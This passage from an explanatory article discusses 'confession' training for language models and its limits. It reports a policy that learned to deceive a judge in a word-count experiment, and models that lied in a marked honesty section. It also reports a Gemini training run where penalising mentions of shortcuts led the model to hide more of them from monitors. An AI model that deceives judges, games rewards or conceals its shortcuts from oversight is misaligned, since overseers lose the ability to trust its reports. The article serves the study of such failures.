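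Confessions report faults but don't prevent them, so a user who receives a false answer is no better off unless someone reads the confession and acts on it. Confessions also cover only what developers thought to ask about. In many of Barak and colleagues' monitoring tests, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the model's reasoning, though confessions helped in some cases.

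For factual accuracy, the larger problem is genuine confusion. Almost all the missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. A model that is sure Mary was born in 1515 doesn't know of an error to report. Confessions are more likely to help with guesses, which the model can list as uncertainties, and with false statements about its own work, such as claiming to have checked a source it never opened.

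Researchers outside OpenAI have questioned whether the training made the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed quite well before the training, and OpenAI's team found no deliberate omissions in those confessions. The training may therefore have made its reports more thorough rather than more honest. The word-count experiment is stronger evidence that the training improves honesty, since the policy there did learn to deceive a judge. But OpenAI didn't repeat the experiment without the confession reward, so the confessions might have become accurate anyway.

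Separate rewards also don't guarantee separate behaviour, because the same network writes both outputs. Researchers at Anthropic trained models to use a marked section for honest statements only. When they trained or prompted a model to lie about something in its main answer, it also lied about it in the marked section. None of their versions worked better than training the whole model to be more honest and then asking for an honest statement in the same format. OpenAI's approach may still work at larger scale, especially as its judge doesn't need to know the right answer, so it can score confessions on almost any training task.

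### Penalising admissions

A confession is useful only while the model isn't penalized for admitting a fault. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which Google published when it released the model, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, which by itself could look like a success.

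The model was still taking shortcuts. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, and the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose as much as the signs did, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring, mentions stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention fewer of its shortcuts. This was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model, and it concerned shortcuts on tasks, so the size of the effect in long factual answers could be quite different.

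The same incentive could arise with confessions. If a developer lowers the reward for an answer because the model admits to having invented a source, the model could avoid the penalty either by not inventing sources or by not admitting it, and not admitting it may be easier to learn. A developer can use confessions to find faults, but should penalise an invented source only when a check that doesn't depend on the confession finds it.
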